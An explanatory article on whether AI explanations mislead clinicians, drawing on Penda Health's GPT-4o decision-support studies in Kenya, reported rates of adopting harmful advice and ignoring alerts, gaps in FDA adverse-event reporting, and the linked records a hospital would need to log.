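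Explanations sometimes make clinicians less willing to accept a recommendation. One clinician rejected a recommendation after failing to see why a low blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) would favour fluids over vasopressors. As in the dose study, the chart explained only how the AI had grouped the patient, so the clinician could not have found the reason there. Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan. In a real hospital, clinicians may therefore order another test before accepting or rejecting a surprising recommendation.

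### Short answers and long ones in Kenya

The largest body of field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, into its patient records.

In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to choose a type of answer. The options included a one-paragraph summary, a management plan, and a long answer with several paragraphs about possible diagnoses, tests and treatment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed eight months of logs from 2024 and gathered the views of 42 staff. Some clinicians praised the long answer for learning and for complex cases, but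 clinicians requested it in only 15 percent of 75,519 uses and chose the summary in 61 percent. The share of AI-assisted visits in which they used only the long answer fell from 16 percent in February to 9 percent in September.

Clinicians also rated 31 percent of the answers with a thumbs up or down, and 99.5 percent of those ratings were positive. The ratings are a poor guide to what clinicians did with the answers. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the long answer. In 62 percent of these records, the answer led to no changes in the clinician's notes. Some clinicians may have read it as confirming their plan, although the reviewers found new suggestions about management in 99 percent of the answers.

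The reviewers judged that 115 answers contained a harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations (58 percent) appeared, at least in part, in the final notes. By comparison, when the clinician's first notes posed a risk, the tool reduced it in only about a fifth of encounters. This suggests that clinicians adopted bad advice more readily than good, but the comparison is not quite fair because 37 of the harmful answers left out an important diagnosis. A clinician who had independently missed the same diagnosis could appear to have adopted the AI's omission. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

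### Red alerts

The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and a red signal opens a window with a rationale and a suggested action. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who rated the notes without knowing which group they came from found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

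For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", generating and saving alerts without displaying them. This let Penda measure how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so seeing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

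Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved alert may mean that the clinician did not see it, did not read it, or read it and disagreed. Disagreement was often defensible, since the physicians found no clinically meaningful diagnostic error in 54 percent of visits where the final alert about the diagnosis was red. Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts could therefore also teach them to comply with wrong ones.

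A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, added no incentives. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified, so at least 521 of the 805 decisions not to follow the advice fully were unjustified. Neglect of good advice was therefore a bigger problem in this trial than automation bias.

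In an anonymous survey during Korom and colleagues' study, every clinician with the tool who replied said that it improved their care, and 75 percent called the improvement substantial. But only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied (63 percent). If none of the others saw a substantial improvement, the share among all 57 would be 47 percent. The survey also asked about the tool as a whole, so a clinician who never read a rationale could have given the same answers.

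| Study | Whether clinicians opened the explanation | Time spent on it | Advice not followed | Explanation separated from recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues | On screen; some never mentioned the AI | Only session length, 20 to 50 minutes | 58% of decisions differed at least partly | Yes, but with few decisions and a fixed order |
| Obong’o and colleagues | Requests logged, reading not logged | Not in the logs | Not in the logs | No |
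| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | Requested in every case | Cannot be told from the notes | 62% of answers led to no change | No |
| Korom and colleagues | Red alerts required acknowledgement | Only visit length, 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without | 20% of visits ended in red by the end of the study | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | Alerts appeared automatically | Only visit length, 11 minutes in both groups | 23% of red alerts not followed, 57% followed partly | No |

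Medical search tools could provide better data on whether clinicians check sources, because each source is a link that the software can track. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, review one popular tool, whose chief executive says that every answer comes with sources. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard searches on it and rated the answers to 88 percent of them completely or almost entirely accurate. But their task was to judge the answers, so their ratings don't measure how often a clinician with a patient waiting opens a source.

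### Why incident reports may miss misleading explanations

In the United States, hospitals, manufacturers and members of the public report suspected device problems to an FDA database called MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about 36 of 691 AI devices: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. Readers cannot tell from these totals whether an explanation misled anyone.

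The format of adverse event reports makes misleading explanations hard to find. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report gives the device, the manufacturer, the dates, the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other) and a written description. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes 27 top-level codes for device problems, one of which covers software. An investigator would therefore depend on someone having mentioned the explanation in the written description.

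Suppose the 82-year-old woman has heart failure, but her doctor gives her antibiotics after reading a convincing rationale for pneumonia. The software ran as designed and the doctor made the decision, so the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons for under-reporting, including failure to connect an event with a device, not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting. Events involving software that the FDA exempts from device regulation may not reach the database at all.

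Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that when clinicians are reassured by the absence of an AI alert and miss a diagnosis, the incident record shows only a human omission. They have not tested this idea.

Penda's figures suggest that voluntary reporting can miss many potentially harmful recommendations. During Korom and colleagues' study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, and reviewers concluded that the AI's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. When physicians systematically read 1,469 records from the earlier version, they found 115 potentially harmful recommendations. The two counts measure different things, since most of those recommendations might never have hurt anyone, but a hospital that relied on safety reports alone would not have known about them.

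One of the 12 reports concerned an infant who died after the AI issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. At the time, the alerts were not reliably visible, and the software did not record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. The reviewers could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

### What a hospital would have to log

To find out whether an explanation misled a clinician, a hospital needs a linked record of what she saw, what she decided and what the patient turned out to have. For the example patient, it might look like this:

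| Item | Invented entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before the AI | "Probably heart failure, start diuretics" | Shows whether the clinician was right at first |
| Explanation as displayed | Exact text, image and links, with the model version | The software may word it differently next time |
| Interaction | Opened for 6 seconds; no links followed | Separates an unseen explanation from one she could have read |
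| Decision after the AI | "Pneumonia, start antibiotics" | Reveals a switch, including a partial one |
| Later diagnosis | Heart failure, confirmed by ultrasound | Shows that the switch was harmful |

Penda's second version already records much of this. It saves the notes from when each alert appeared, the alert, and the final notes, so clinicians do not have to enter a separate first decision. The time a window stays open is a less exact measure, because the clinician may be talking to the patient while it is open.

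The later diagnosis is the hardest item to obtain. It has to come from new evidence, because if a clinician copies "pneumonia" from the screen into the notes, the record will agree with the AI even if the AI was wrong. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39 percent responded, and the callers asked whether patients felt better rather than what illness they had turned out to have.

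To isolate the effect of the explanation, a hospital would also have to show every clinician the recommendation but hide the rationale in a random half of cases, saving the hidden text as Penda did in shadow mode. Suppose that clinicians adopt 58 percent of harmful recommendations when they see a rationale, as in the safety review, and 48 percent when they do not. Researchers would need about 390 harmful recommendations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If 7.8 percent of answers are harmful, that means reviewing about 10,000 encounters, and more if the same clinicians appear repeatedly. Penda's clinics see that many patients in about ten days, but expert reviewers would have to read nearly seven times as many records as in the safety review.
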